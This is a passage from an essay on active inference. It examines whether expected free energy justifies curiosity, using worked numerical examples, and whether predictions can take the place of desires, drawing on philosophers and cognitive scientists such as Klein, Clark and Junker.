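The first term is expected surprisal relative to the agent's preferences, which is the negative of expected utility. The expression in braces is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. This difference, the expected information gain, equals the average amount by which the observation will shift the agent's beliefs about the state. Psychologists call this shift "Bayesian surprise" and distinguish it from surprisal. So a plan with low expected free energy leads to outcomes with low surprisal and high Bayesian surprise.

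The surprisal in this formula also differs from the surprisal in earlier sections because it is relative to the agent's preferences, not its model's predictions. If a commuter correctly predicts that the train will be late again, a late train has low surprisal under the commuter's model but high surprisal relative to the commuter's preferences. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that some older work treated the distributions of predicted and preferred outcomes as the same. The next section discusses whether a preferred outcome is a prediction or a desire.

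### The light switch

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives switching on a light in the dark as an example of an action with low expected free energy. Suppose an agent is in a dark room that contains either a piano or a billiard table, and considers the two equally likely. If it leaves the light off, it will see only darkness in either case. If it switches the light on, it will see which one the room contains.

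If the agent has no preference among the three observations, each has a preferred probability of 1/3 and a surprisal of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Staying in the dark teaches the agent nothing, so this option scores 1.10. Switching on the light resolves the uncertainty between two equally likely states, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This option therefore scores 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41. The table also includes two other sets of preferences and a faulty bulb that would make the agent seem to see A or B at random, regardless of which was there.

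| Preferred probability of "dark" (remainder split equally) | Plan | Expected surprisal relative to preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Stay in the dark | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1/3 | Switch on the light | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | Use the faulty bulb | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | Stay in the dark | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | Switch on the light | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
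| 0.8 | Stay in the dark | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | Switch on the light | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

When darkness has a preferred probability of 0.8, the agent stays in the dark because its preference for darkness outweighs the value of the information. When that probability is 0.4, the agent is curious enough to switch on the light, even though this raises its expected surprisal from 0.92 to 1.20.

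The faulty bulb is no better than the dark, because its risk is 0.41, the same as the working bulb's, but its ambiguity is 0.69. Under the 2013 score, which leaves out ambiguity, the faulty bulb would be as attractive as the working one.

The dark room has no ambiguity, since the agent knows exactly what it will observe there. Sweeney and colleagues say that low ambiguity means observations reliably reveal their hidden causes, but the dark room is an exception, because the agent will observe "dark" in either state and so learns nothing about which state it is in. The light is attractive in this example because it makes the agent's observations more varied without making them ambiguous.

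Once the agent knows that the room contains a piano, switching on the light would yield no information. With equal preferences, both plans then score 1.10, so the agent has no reason to prefer the light. If the agent is only 90% sure of the piano, the light offers 0.33 nats of information, which lowers that plan's score to 0.77 and gives the agent some reason to choose it. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* makes the general point that information gain disappears once new observations stop changing the agent's beliefs. This is an attractive feature of the theory, because people also lose interest in a question once they know the answer.

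The first set of preferences looks neutral but favours light. The light is on in two of the three possible observations, so an agent that gives each observation 1/3 gives light a total of 2/3. An agent with no preference between light and dark would instead give "dark" 0.5 and each of the two sights 0.25. Both plans would then score 0.69, and the agent would have no reason to touch the switch. In this example, the agent switches on the light exactly when it gives darkness a preferred probability below one half, so its curiosity is hard to distinguish from a preference for light.

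The result also depends on the scale of the agent's utilities. In ordinary decision theory, multiplying all of someone's utilities by three makes no difference to what they should do. In active inference it does, because utilities are logarithms of probabilities and the agent adds them to an amount of information. If we triple the utilities of the agent that gives darkness a probability of 0.4 and convert them back into probabilities, darkness rises to 0.54 and the agent stays where it is. Scholz, Otte and colleagues (2022), in *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents*, add a parameter that sets the weight of uncertainty against preferences. This is reasonable engineering, but it means that the engineers decide how much the agent should care about uncertainty.

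### More surprise now for less later

Seth and colleagues, in their reply to Sun and Firestone, offer an explanation of why an agent that wants less surprise should value information. An agent that learns about its surroundings can do more to make its later observations fit its expectations, so over a long enough period it can be worth leaving the dark room, even if doing so is surprising at first.

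Suppose the light in the light-switch example would reveal which of two shops is open this week, and the agent has to order its meals before any of them arrive. It gives being fed a preferred probability of 0.9 and going hungry 0.1. Its average surprisal for a day's meals is 1.20 nats if it guesses which shop is open and 0.11 if it knows, so knowing reduces surprisal by 1.10 nats for each day's meals. An agent with no preference among the three observations should therefore switch on the light. This follows from adding up expected surprisal, without giving the agent a separate reward for information.

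So Seth and colleagues are right that a surprise minimiser would seek useful information, but how much it would seek depends on how far ahead it looks. If it gives darkness a preferred probability of 0.8, switching on the light adds 2.08 nats of surprise at the time. That is more than the 1.10 nats the agent would avoid over one day's meals, but less than the 2.20 it would avoid over two days' meals. The agent therefore switches on the light if it is ordering for two days, but not if it is ordering for one.

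Sun and Firestone object that the theory doesn't specify this horizon. Seth and colleagues refer only to "long temporal horizons" and "the future", and Sun and Firestone ask whether they mean "A day? A lifetime? The arc of our species?" If a theorist can choose the horizon after seeing what someone did, the theory will fit almost any behaviour. Researchers have to choose a horizon when they run simulations. Scholz and colleagues, for instance, limit their agents to a fixed number of future steps and average the score over them. Researchers would still have to find out what horizon people use.

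Sun and Firestone also object that people do many things that teach them nothing useful. They replay a favourite song or reread a poem they know well. A terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to benefit from anything learned on it. Seth and colleagues call rollercoaster riding and poetry reading "rare" and admit that their approach may not explain them in detail. They add that models of expected free energy make testable predictions about other things, such as eye movements. Sun and Firestone reply that this gets the priorities backwards, because art, adventure and personal growth are central to the lives people want and are what the dark-room problem is about.

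The song and the trip pose different problems. When someone plays a song for the hundredth time, the information gain is close to zero, so expected free energy can explain the choice only by giving the song a high preferred probability. This is mathematically consistent, but it amounts to saying that the person likes the song. The trip might bring a good deal of information, which would favour going under the formula even if the patient could never use it. But the argument about long-term surprise applies only to information that the patient will live to use. For the last trip, the defence of curiosity therefore depends on the information term itself, and on whether that term follows from minimising free energy.

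### Does the information term follow from minimising free energy?

In their reply, Seth and colleagues say that the terms which encourage exploration "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism, instead of being bolted on". Three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, came to a different view of expected free energy in another paper. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) sets out the usual argument for the quantity as a kind of reductio. On this argument, everything about an organism must change to minimise free energy, including its choice of plans. An agent that believed it would choose plans in any other way would not be a free-energy minimiser. To be consistent, it must therefore believe that it will choose the plans that minimise free energy in the future.

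Even if we accept this argument, it doesn't tell us how to calculate the free energy of observations that haven't happened yet. Millidge and colleagues think the natural way is to keep the ordinary formula and average it over the observations that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF. If p*(o,s) is the agent's model adjusted to reflect its preferences, the two candidates are

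FEF = average of [ ln q(s|o) − ln p*(o,s) ],

G = average of [ ln q(s) − ln p*(o,s) ].

Like ordinary free energy, the FEF uses the belief the agent would have after making the observation, while expected free energy uses the belief it has beforehand. Expected free energy equals the FEF minus the average of ln q(s|o) − ln q(s), which is the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues therefore conclude that the information term is "present by construction".

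In the light-switch example, the FEF equals the expected surprisal in the table. With equal preferences, staying in the dark and switching on the light both have an FEF of 1.10, so the agent is indifferent between them. With a preferred probability of 0.4 for darkness, the FEF is 0.92 for staying and 1.20 for switching, so the agent stays in the dark, whereas an agent that minimises expected free energy turns on the light. Millidge and colleagues say that the FEF actively discourages exploration, because it includes information gain as a penalty. In this example, however, switching on the light adds 0.69 nats to the FEF by changing the agent's beliefs and subtracts the same amount by improving the fit between those beliefs and its observations, so learning is neither rewarded nor punished overall.

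The FEF is also useful for the same reason as free energy. It is never lower than the expected surprisal, so making it small guarantees that the expected surprisal is small too. Expected free energy is usually lower than the expected surprisal. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, the difference is the amount of information it expects to gain. An agent can therefore reduce its expected free energy by learning more, even if its expected surprisal stays the same or rises, as happened when the preferred probability of darkness was 0.4.

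The information term does not measure how much future surprise the information would prevent. It appears in the calculation for the light switch even though that calculation looks only one step ahead, where information has no later use. It also has the same value of 0.69 whether the light reveals where to order food or which of two pieces of furniture is in the room. The term might still be defended as a stand-in for the long-term benefits of knowing more. Seth and colleagues suggest something like this when they describe it as a way of balancing short-term against long-term free energy. As a rule of thumb this may be quite good, since an animal seldom knows in advance what information it will need. Millidge and colleagues suspect that deriving the best way to explore would require a model of several connected time steps and of how the agent learns.

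"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes an alternative called the free energy of the expected future. It measures the divergence between the hidden states and observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Unlike expected free energy, it becomes ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived, so an agent could use the same quantity for perceiving and planning. The paper argues that this gives it a stronger claim to follow from the free-energy principle. It still includes a term that favours gaining information.

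But with preferences set up as in the light-switch example, the new score reduces to risk alone, which is the 2013 score. It gives 1.10 for staying in the dark and 0.41 for switching on the light, but also 0.41 for the faulty bulb. Millidge and colleagues note that their score draws agents towards states in which observations are less certain. They describe this as an additional incentive to explore, but it would also encourage an agent with a faulty bulb to watch noise.

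According to the 2021 paper on exploration, curiosity comes from the aim of making the expected future match the desired one. This seems right, and it explains the chocolate bar example as well as the light example. An agent whose preferences are spread over many outcomes can match them only by having varied outcomes, which will often be informative. But matching a distribution is a different aim from having as little surprise as possible, which would lead the agent to always buy its favourite bar.

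Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy in models, and they leave open which quantity, if any, the free-energy principle requires. Their analysis covers agents that act in discrete steps, and they allow that the older continuous-time theory might contain a deeper connection. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, suggest that the information terms can also represent how much of its limited resources an agent uses to process information.

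### Recent derivations

Papers disagree about where expected free energy comes from. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still defines it as the variational free energy that an agent expects to accumulate by following a plan. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) denies that the usual formula is the expected value of any variational free energy, and notes that several surveys and tutorials adopt the formula as a definition without trying to justify it. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), for example, proves that the two forms of expected free energy are equal but leaves the reasons for using it outside its scope.

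Sweeney and colleagues call the minimisation of expected free energy a "modeling postulate", comparable to decision theory's assumption that agents maximise expected utility. They add that its form is not arbitrary, because something like it emerges from the physics of randomly fluctuating systems. If it is a postulate, active inference describes agents that value information, just as decision theory describes agents that value whatever is in their utility function. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) treats the information term as an especially clear difference between active inference and the standard model of decisions under uncertainty.

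Champion and colleagues tried to derive four common versions of expected free energy from a single definition. The main choice is whether risk concerns observations, as in the formula above, or hidden states. The hidden-state definition has a justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states at some point in the future, but Champion and colleagues could recover only two of the four versions from it, and neither contains information gain. The observation definition yields all four versions under certain conditions, including the one with information gain, but nobody has yet given it a rigorous justification.

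They also found that an agent's preferences about observations can conflict with its preferences about states. Suppose a gauge reads "safe" 60% of the time when a machine is safe and 40% of the time when it isn't. An agent might want to see "safe" 80% of the time, but even a machine that is always safe would give that reading only 60% of the time. Solving the equations for the preferred states gives impossible probabilities of 2 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe". Modellers can avoid the problem by stating preferences about only observations or only states, but they then can't assume that a result about one kind of agent holds for the other.

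Champion and colleagues also discuss a more ambitious derivation, published by Friston and others in 2023, that starts from the physics of the free-energy principle. It links the two kinds of free energy and makes the different versions of expected free energy agree, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations. If the system has a finite number of distinct states, each state must always produce the same observation, and no two states can share one. The ambiguity term is then redundant, though Friston and colleagues keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The derivation doesn't cover dark rooms, where an agent most obviously needs to turn on the light, because the room with the piano and the room with the billiard table both look dark.

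Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, instead keep ordinary variational free energy and change the agent's model. Besides its preferences, they give the agent "epistemic priors". One makes a plan more probable if it could lead to a wider range of states. Another makes states more probable if they leave less doubt about what the agent will observe, and a third favours combinations of states and observations that would teach the agent about the parameters of its model. With these priors, variational free energy splits into expected free energy and a penalty for changing the agent's beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that learn several sets of parameters, and adds a correction because minimising variational free energy would otherwise favour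 acting at random.

Nuijten and colleagues see this as bringing planning into line with the free-energy principle, since perception, learning and planning all minimise the same quantity. The change improves the mathematics and opens planning to inference methods that engineers already use. But it confirms that curiosity has to be built in. Nuijten and colleagues describe their epistemic priors as necessary for the information-gathering that distinguishes active inference from older methods of planning by inference. These priors are unusual because they depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out, whereas a prior is normally set before inference begins.

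*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise describes planning as the result of giving an agent a prior belief that it will follow paths with low expected free energy. Evolution might well have supplied such a prior, as it may have supplied the prediction of a normal body temperature, since animals that look around tend to find more food and notice more predators. But this benefit would explain equally well why an animal simply likes finding things out, even if it has no interest in reducing surprise.

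## Can predictions do the work of desires?

A commuter can be certain that the train will be late and still want it to be on time. Most philosophers would say the commuter's belief and desire are different kinds of mental state. Some proponents of predictive processing think the brain needs only one kind, prediction. If they are right, the strong reading becomes much more plausible, because a brain that contains only predictions has no other obvious source of motivation. But if people also have desires that are not predictions, something besides reducing surprise moves them to act.

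### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. According to the modern Humean theory of motivation, as Junker and colleagues set it out, explaining why someone did one thing to achieve another requires both a belief and a desire. It also holds that desires do not reduce to beliefs and that only desires can motivate action. "Desire" here includes thirst and greed, but also approval, admiration and the judgement that something is one's duty. In this sense, a man who visits a dull uncle out of duty has a desire to visit him.

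Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by asking what should change when a mental state and the world disagree. In Elizabeth Anscombe's well-known example from 1957, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and in the detective's notes but margarine is in the basket, the man should change what is in the basket and the detective should change the notes. Beliefs, like the notes, have a mind-to-world direction of fit, while desires, like the list, have a world-to-mind direction of fit.

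Someone who rejects the Humean theory can accept this distinction but hold that one kind of state can have either direction of fit. For example, the cold animal's prediction of 37 degrees was partly an estimate that evidence could lower and partly a target that made the animal shiver. Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Junker and colleagues report that Friston has sometimes endorsed the picture of a mind without goals, drives or rewards, known in the literature as a "desert landscape", while Clark has resisted it.

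### Klein's objections

In 2018, Klein asked why an agent that only wants to remove prediction errors wouldn't simply change its predictions. Someone who is starving could stop predicting that they eat when they are hungry. Klein argues that this option always seems to be open, even though taking it would kill them. The usual answer is that some predictions are too precise to revise. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that such proposals are "either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable".

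The intractability comes from choosing between actions. An agent with desires can rank its options by combining how likely each outcome is with how good it would be. An agent with only predictions seems to need a prediction of what it will do in every combination of circumstances, and twenty yes-or-no circumstances give more than a million combinations. Klein compares this to the very small computers that mathematicians have designed on paper. They have only a few parts and can compute anything computable, but only because the programmer has put all the complexity into the input. A mind with one principle might similarly look simple because the theorist has put everything complicated into its predictions.

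*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021) adds a problem about learning what is worth having. Junker and colleagues explain it with a case of contaminated water. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water", and updates it by counting, as the learning agent in the dark room did. If the prediction has the weight of ten past observations, twenty spells of thirst without water will lower the probability to 0.3, and the agent may stop looking for water when it most needs it. If the prediction has the weight of ten thousand, the same twenty spells will leave the probability at almost 0.9, so the agent will keep looking.

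But suppose the agent learns that the water is contaminated. If this counts as one more observation against ten thousand, it hardly matters, and the agent drinks. To survive, the agent must keep its prediction through twenty failures and drop it after a single warning, and no fixed weight on the prediction allows both. Adding an exception for contaminated water would not be enough because, as with the prediction about leaving dark rooms, nobody could be born with all the exceptions they would need. Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "Any values can go with any credences". On the Humean view, someone who hears about the contamination can start to prefer bottled drinks without changing their other beliefs.

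The water case may not be Klein's best. A defender could replace the stock of exceptions with a firm prediction of being well and not thirsty, plus ordinary knowledge of what makes people ill. The agent could then work out that it should avoid the water, even if it had never met such a case. A Humean would say something similar, since the person's underlying desire to be healthy hasn't changed.

Changes in what people value for its own sake are harder to explain. A man may lose interest in stamps after collecting them for thirty years without learning anything new about them. A defender could say that the man predicted enjoyment and stopped getting it. But if the failed prediction were the only problem, he could fix it by learning to expect boredom, and he would then have no reason to stop going to stamp fairs.

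### The free-energy principle as an idealisation

A defender can avoid these objections by falling back on the free-energy principle, which does not specify how a brain works. Klein allows this, but thinks that the principle is then an idealised model and literally false of the world. Klein adds, more hopefully, that real organisms may have many kinds of motivational state, all consistent with the idealised principle. An animal could have separate mechanisms for hunger, fear and curiosity, and a physicist could still describe it as minimising free energy. In that case the principle doesn't compete with desires, so it can't replace them.

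Junker and colleagues similarly conclude that the principle would rule out desires only if it described the mechanism by which organisms persist and that mechanism did not involve desires. If the principle is only an "as if" description, rocks, oil drops and people might persist in completely different ways, and people might do so by wanting things.

In a 2020 note, Klein makes the related point that describing a phenomenon with mathematical precision does not show that one has found the mechanism behind it. Klein's example is Chomsky, who came to accept that a theory of grammar must fit what we know about the biology of speakers. Two theories can allow exactly the same sentences even though one of them is wrong about how people produce those sentences. Similarly, a theory that redescribes every desire as a prediction might get all of someone's behaviour right and still be wrong about what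 goes on in their brain.

Friston and the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who published a book on idealised models of the mind in 2025, have debated idealisation online. One reader of *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff's side of the exchange, objected that applying a model of physical systems to things that have meaning is a bigger problem than idealisation. If the reader is right, adding realistic detail to the model would not turn it into a theory of desire.

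### Optimism and pessimism

Optimistic priors are supposed to predict favourable states, and Sun and Firestone ask what makes a state favourable. Being optimistic roughly means predicting that what you want will happen, so we can't tell which predictions are optimistic until we know what the agent wants. Most people might optimistically predict a feast with friends, but an optimistic ascetic would predict a day of meditation alone. If we have to refer to desires to identify the optimistic predictions, the theory hasn't replaced desires with predictions.

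A defender could define "favourable" by what helped the agent's ancestors survive and reproduce. Sun and Firestone reply that the ascetic shows people are not bound by their evolutionary drives. The defender could also drop the word "optimistic" and speak only of predictions that resist revision. This avoids the circularity, but the theory must then list which predictions resist revision in each person. For the ascetic and her friends, that list would closely resemble a list of what they want.

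Sun and Firestone also point out that people often make predictions and hope to be wrong. Suppose you are going out for the evening and give a probability of 0.8 to drinking too much. Drinking too much then has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and staying sober 1.61, so an agent that made its predictions come true would drink too much. By the same reasoning, if you had warned your friends, they should buy you another round to avoid being surprised. In reality, people in this situation take less cash or ask a friend to keep an eye on them. Similarly, expecting a stock-market crash doesn't give anyone a reason to cause one, and people who expect their candidate to lose do not start canvassing for the opponent.

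Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that you may be mistaken about what you predict, and your brain predicts a sober evening. This would make people remarkably ignorant of their own minds. The second is that you may predict that you will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it. This reply needs an account of how the brain chooses between the two, and it does not help with the crash or the election.

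Van de Cruys and colleagues have a better reply. They say that precise predictions about the body produce movement, and no reflex in a trader's arm would bring down the stock market. This answers the crash example, but people do use their arms to drink. A defender would have to say that the prediction that you will drink too much is not precise enough to start a movement. Yet you may be very confident of it, having drunk too much on each of the last ten Fridays. If you can be confident of a prediction without it moving you, then the precision that produces action is not just confidence.

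### Desires as precise predictions

Andy Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2019) is the fullest defence of the view that the mind has no separate desires. Clark describes desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, some of which can cause action. On this view, a desire is a counterfactual prediction, a prediction of what you would observe if you acted in a certain way. When you want coffee, your brain predicts the taste and warmth that drinking some would bring. You aren't drinking any, so there is a prediction error, which you can remove by making coffee. The prediction is like a belief because it represents what would follow from an action, and like a desire because it tends to bring the action about.

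Most counterfactual predictions don't move anyone to act. You can predict very accurately what licking the kitchen wall would be like without wanting to do it. Clark answers that precision shifts from one prediction to another as the body and its surroundings change. Low blood sugar, for example, shifts it towards predictions about food. Clark accepts that bodily needs are only some of our motives, but thinks shifts in precision can explain the others too. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) reports Clark's view that rival theories do no better at explaining why some possibilities move us and others don't. This is a fair point, since decision theory doesn't explain where people's utilities come from either, but decision theorists don't claim to have done away with utilities.

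Clark's account also has to distinguish wanting something from seeming to have it. Many predictive-processing theorists think that what we perceive is the brain's best current hypothesis about the world. In a footnote, Klein credits Wolfgang Schwartz with noticing that this view, taken literally, would mean we act by hallucinating our goals. Someone who wanted coffee would see a cup in front of them and then move to make it real. Calling the prediction counterfactual avoids this problem, because the brain can represent that a cup would be there without representing that one is there. But then the cup's absence doesn't make the prediction wrong, so it is less clear why there is an error for action to remove.

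Van de Cruys and colleagues use precision to explain how people gain and lose goals. They call a prediction's direction of fit "a constant negotiation", which depends on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the expected state. When the child who thinks she is a maths whiz revises that view, for example, something like a goal becomes something like a belief. People may also take up a goal because they are reducing errors faster than they expected, as a beginner on the guitar might in the first few weeks. And people often work out what they value from what they find themselves doing.

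This explains why few of our goals are absolute, which simple theories of motivation tend to leave out. Van de Cruys and colleagues complain that such theories assume a fixed set of universal goals, such as status and autonomy. Many people do lose ambitions that turn out to be hopeless, but being confident that you can attain something is different from wanting it. A widower may want his wife back for the rest of his life with no hope of it, and nearly everyone could eat a spoonful of salt tonight but doesn't want to.

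Another proposal, by the philosopher Miller Tate, starts from the idea that a motivational state has to initiate an action, guide it and keep it under control. Junker and colleagues cite it as an account of motivation in terms of predictions that the agent can't revise. Such a prediction seems suited to all three functions. The prediction error starts the movement, the remaining error corrects it along the way, and the movement stops when the error is gone. This explains well how a motivational state might work once someone has it. It doesn't explain how a person comes to have that state instead of another, or how they could stop having it, which was Klein's question about learning.

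It is also unclear what adjusts the precision. Junker and colleagues point out that if the person adjusts it to suit their purposes, the theory still relies on desires, and it explains one agent by assuming another inside it. If an automatic process adjusts it, that process has to pick out what matters in each new situation. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference has not explained how agents identify what is relevant, but adds that no other framework in cognitive science has either.

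### Why psychologists might want both

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) accept that a theory with only predictions could connect psychology with the rest of the natural sciences, but they think it would leave psychologists unable to explain some kinds of behaviour. They suggest that a belief-like state could be a pattern of activity in a sensory system that tracks what is probable, and a desire-like state could be a signal that tracks what is valuable, so beliefs and desires need not be sentences in the head.

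Yon and colleagues base their main argument on the example of reaching for a mug. If a single state serves as both belief and desire, it can't represent both that your hand is by your side and that you want it to be holding the mug. Active inference deals with this by giving little precision to the evidence that the hand has not moved yet. Yon and colleagues describe precision as "zero-sum", meaning that giving more weight to a prediction gives less to the evidence against it. A prediction that works as a desire is therefore a poor guide to what is happening. But people can watch their hands while they reach and correct the movement if something unexpectedly disturbs it. Yon and colleagues conclude that some levels of the brain may not distinguish between beliefs and desires, but that others must.

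Defenders could say that the brain turns down signals from the muscles but still relies on the eyes. This may be enough for a simple reach. But the brain presumably also predicts seeing the hand at the mug, and it has to maintain that prediction too while the hand is still on its way.

Yon and colleagues also mention drug addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and research suggests that separate mechanisms underlie liking and wanting. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. A defender of Clark's view could say that the urge is a precise prediction about the body and the belief is a separate prediction about the world. This describes the cases well enough, but it brings back two kinds of state, one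 that drives action and one that tracks the facts.

They suggest that predictive processing could restore the distinction by using models in which an agent makes separate predictions about the world and about what it might do. They would welcome this change, but think it would only partly achieve the aim of explaining everything through error reduction. Such models would also distinguish animals, which make predictions about the future, from viruses, which do not.

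### Two theories of motivation

Junker and colleagues argue that this separation has already happened, and that both sides have overlooked it because "predictive processing" now covers two theories. In the optimistic version, agents act to make their optimistic priors come true. In the preference version, which Junker and colleagues date to 2015, agents score their plans by expected free energy.

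The standard models of the preference version store the agent's knowledge in two tables of probabilities. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and table B gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. A third table, C, lists the preferred outcomes. The agent revises A and B as it learns about its surroundings, but most models have no rule for revising C.

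Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that can see red or blue and prefers to see red. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue, but it still prefers red. The agent therefore has an expectation that fits the world and a preference that the world does not satisfy, and it updates them separately. Junker and colleagues conclude that it has beliefs and desires in the Humean sense.

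Suppose the agent has learned to give blue a probability of 0.99 wherever it goes, while its preferred distribution gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1. It then sees reddish light under a door, so it gives red a probability of 0.3 on the other side.

| Plan | Average surprisal relative to what the agent has learned to expect | Average surprisal relative to its preferred outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 0.06 | 2.28 |
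| Go through the door | 1.39 | 1.64 |

The agent goes through the door because it scores the plans against its preferences. If it scored them against what it had learned to expect, it would stay. An agent in the optimistic version could also go through, but only if it kept expecting red after seeing nothing but blue, which would make it wrong about its world.

The preference version also deals with the evening out. Suppose you give getting drunk a probability of 0.8 if you take your bank card and 0.3 if you take only a little cash, and your preferred distribution gives it 0.1. Leaving aside anything you might learn, taking cash has a lower score (0.76) than taking the card (1.86), so you leave the card at home. Your pessimistic prediction helps you avoid getting drunk, as it should. In a similar example from Junker and colleagues, someone on a diet can recognise that eating a cake would satisfy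 a preference for rich food and still choose something else. In the optimistic version, the dieter would have to predict stubbornly that they won't eat the cake.

Parr and other proponents describe the same models differently, writing in their 2022 textbook that active inference "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution over a set of states. Whether such a distribution is a belief in the ordinary sense depends on what the agent does with it. The agent uses the numbers in C as a standard for choosing actions and doesn't correct them when the world turns out to be different, so they work as desires even though they are called beliefs.

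This seems right about the models, but their separation is clear partly because C never changes. Klein's challenge was about how values change. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, note that an agent can also learn its own preferences. In the simulations that Junker and colleagues examine, the agent explores at first, then learns to prefer whatever it has observed most often. Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a traveller in an Italian village with one restaurant, who orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, decides that it is their favourite, and eats it every night for the rest of their life.

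Real people can dislike a dish after one mouthful, and they get tired of their favourites. In one simulation, the agent ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal, so it learned to prefer the obstacles. The same rule would remove the blue-and-red agent's desire for red. If its preference started with the weight of ten observations, nine of them red, then after 98 sightings of blue it would give red a probability of only 9/108, or about 0.08, and would prefer blue just because it had seen nothing else.

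### Parsimony or completeness

Junker and colleagues conclude that supporters of predictive processing must choose between parsimony and a complete theory of agency. They can keep predictions as the only kind of state and Bayesian updating as the only way to revise them, but then they have trouble explaining how people choose between actions, learn what is worth having or want something they do not expect. Or they can accept preferences that change by rules of their own, but predictive processing would then resemble reinforcement learning and decision theory, which already represent values separately from probabilities.

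The dilemma matters less to someone who never wanted to abolish desires. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire. Their reply, as Kiverstein and colleagues report it, is that preferred outcomes play the part of desires when we describe the agent psychologically. They compare someone who badly wants ice cream with someone who would quite like some and someone who doesn't care. The gap between actual and preferred situations is largest for the first person, which explains why that person is in the greatest hurry to find ice cream.

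Kiverstein and colleagues ask why the size of a prediction error should make a difference to motivation, since someone could have a large error about ice cream and do nothing about it. They think affect is what moves people, and they understand it broadly as a lack of indifference to one's own existence. Like other enactivists, they start from a living body in its surroundings instead of from representations in the brain.

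The account begins with what others have called first priors, such as the precise expectation of a normal body temperature. Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to the habits and skills that make up a person's way of life, such as having coffee in the morning or speaking a second language. A departure from a first prior feels good or bad and prepares the body to act. These feelings also help set precision. Bodily arousal tracks how uncertain a situation is, and good and bad feelings track how well the agent's plans are working. When plans work badly, the agent relies more on habit.

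Some possible actions seem inviting and others repel us. If someone gets into a lift and stands too close, you step back because the distance feels wrong, without first picturing a better one. Gallery visitors move in the same way until they are at the right distance from a painting. Kiverstein and colleagues call this a tendency to improve one's grip on a situation, and regard it as a concern that comes with being alive.

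This gives a more recognisable picture of wanting than one in which an agent compares two probability distributions. It also suggests how precision could shift without someone inside the brain to shift it. But it isn't clear that the account escapes the dilemma. Kiverstein and colleagues say that affect arises from prediction errors about first priors. If affect is nothing more than such an error, we can ask again why it motivates anyone. If it involves caring about the error, then the caring is what motivates, and a Humean would readily call it a desire. The account also has some difficulty with people who dislike their way of life. A smoker who longs to quit, for example, wants to be someone else, even though the habit is part of who they are.

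*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) also gives feeling a central role but denies that we need to divide mental states into beliefs and desires. It defines desire as an inference from a general sense of how well things are going down to how much precision to give particular plans in the present context. This might explain why someone has more energy for everything on a good day. But feeling that life is going well doesn't make anyone want tea instead of coffee, so the object of the desire has to come from lower down, perhaps from the preferred outcomes.

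Friston's recent collaborations seem to favour completeness. A short commentary by van Lieshout, Zhang, Friston and Bekkering (2025) on motivated behaviour divides expected free energy into the intrinsic value of information and the extrinsic value of getting what one prefers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), go further in *Active Inference*. Citing Junker and colleagues, they write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire, and they treat what the agent infers about the world as its beliefs and its preferred outcomes as its desires. This is hard to reconcile with the claim Friston endorsed six years earlier that there is no essential difference between beliefs and desires.

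Their own example supports the later view. A simulated agent is in a maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. It can't leave an arm once it has entered, but it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it prefers cheese, it visits the cue. If it prefers to see the same thing twice in a row, it goes straight into an arm, because it will keep seeing whatever it finds there. The two agents can have the same beliefs about the maze, and only their preferences explain why they behave differently. Wilson and colleagues want to use such models to study artificial agents, and suggest controlling the more capable ones by changing their preferences. That makes sense only if one can change preferences without changing beliefs.

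Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, would see this flexibility as a drawback. They describe predictive processing as a universal modelling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, which can help scientists develop theories but isn't itself a unifying theory. If modellers can put anything they like in the table of preferences, they learn little about the agent beyond what they put there.

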